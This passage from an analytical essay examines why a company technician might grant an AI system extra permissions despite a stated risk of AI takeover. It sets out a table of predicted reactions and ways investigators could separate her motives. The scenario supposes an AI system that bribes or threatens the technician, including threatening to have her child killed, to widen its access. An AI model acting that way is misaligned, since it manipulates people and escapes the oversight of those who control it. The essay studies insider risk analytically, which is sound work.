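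A threat could explain her behaviour even if she didn't discount the harm. If the system had convinced her that it could have her child killed, she might accept that the favour adds 8,200 expected deaths and still grant it. Many parents would do the same, and most people would judge her less harshly than someone who did it for $1,000. With a milder threat, such as revealing an embarrassing secret, she would again need to think of the harm as small.

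These explanations predict different behaviour when circumstances change. The entries below are predictions, not results.

| Why she helps | If the stated risk were 1,000 times higher | If the money or threat disappeared | If she worked out the expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is numb to numbers or rounds down small chances | Might hardly react | No change | Would probably refuse |
| She disbelieves the danger | No change, because she doubts the figure | No change | Would dispute the one in a million |
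| She welcomes AI rule | Would be more willing | No change | Would still agree |
| She needs the money | Would ask for more, or refuse | Would stop | Would hesitate, but might agree |
| She is under threat | Would be more reluctant | Would stop and might report it | Would still agree, because she already took the harm seriously |

Numbness to harm spread across humanity and disbelief that the system is dangerous are the hardest to tell apart, because in both cases the helper says the risk is nothing to worry about. One way to distinguish them is to ask whether she would let the same system manage her savings or her mother's medication unsupervised. She should have little objection if she thinks the system is harmless, but will probably refuse if she discounts only the harm to humanity, because harm to her mother is easy to picture.

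Another way to tell numbness to numbers from disbelief in AI takeover is to vary how many people are at risk. Suppose one request carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing a named colleague, and another carries the same chance of killing everyone. A technician who is numb to numbers will be about as willing to grant the second request as the first, or more willing. But a technician who disbelieves stories of AI takeover, though not of ordinary accidents, may also refuse only the first. The second request should therefore threaten a city through a familiar danger, such as a chemical leak. A technician who only disbelieves in AI takeover has no reason to dismiss that danger, but one who is numb to numbers will still tend to discount it.

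Real motives will often be mixed. A technician who needs money has a motive to believe that the danger is exaggerated, much as the students in Exley's experiments valued a risky donation less when they could keep the money instead. Someone who has already helped may also come to welcome AI rule because that view makes her earlier help look better.

Her explanation after the company discovers the favour would be weak evidence, since a helper who took money has reason to say that she was threatened or never believed in the danger. Her actions before the discovery would be better evidence. Bargaining over the price suggests that she wanted money, and trying to get help suggests that she was afraid. If she offered the system further access that it hadn't requested, she probably wanted it to succeed. If she extended the permission openly, left the logs alone and mentioned it to a colleague, she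 probably thought it didn't matter, though investigators would still have to find out whether she had doubted the danger or never thought about how many people it threatened.
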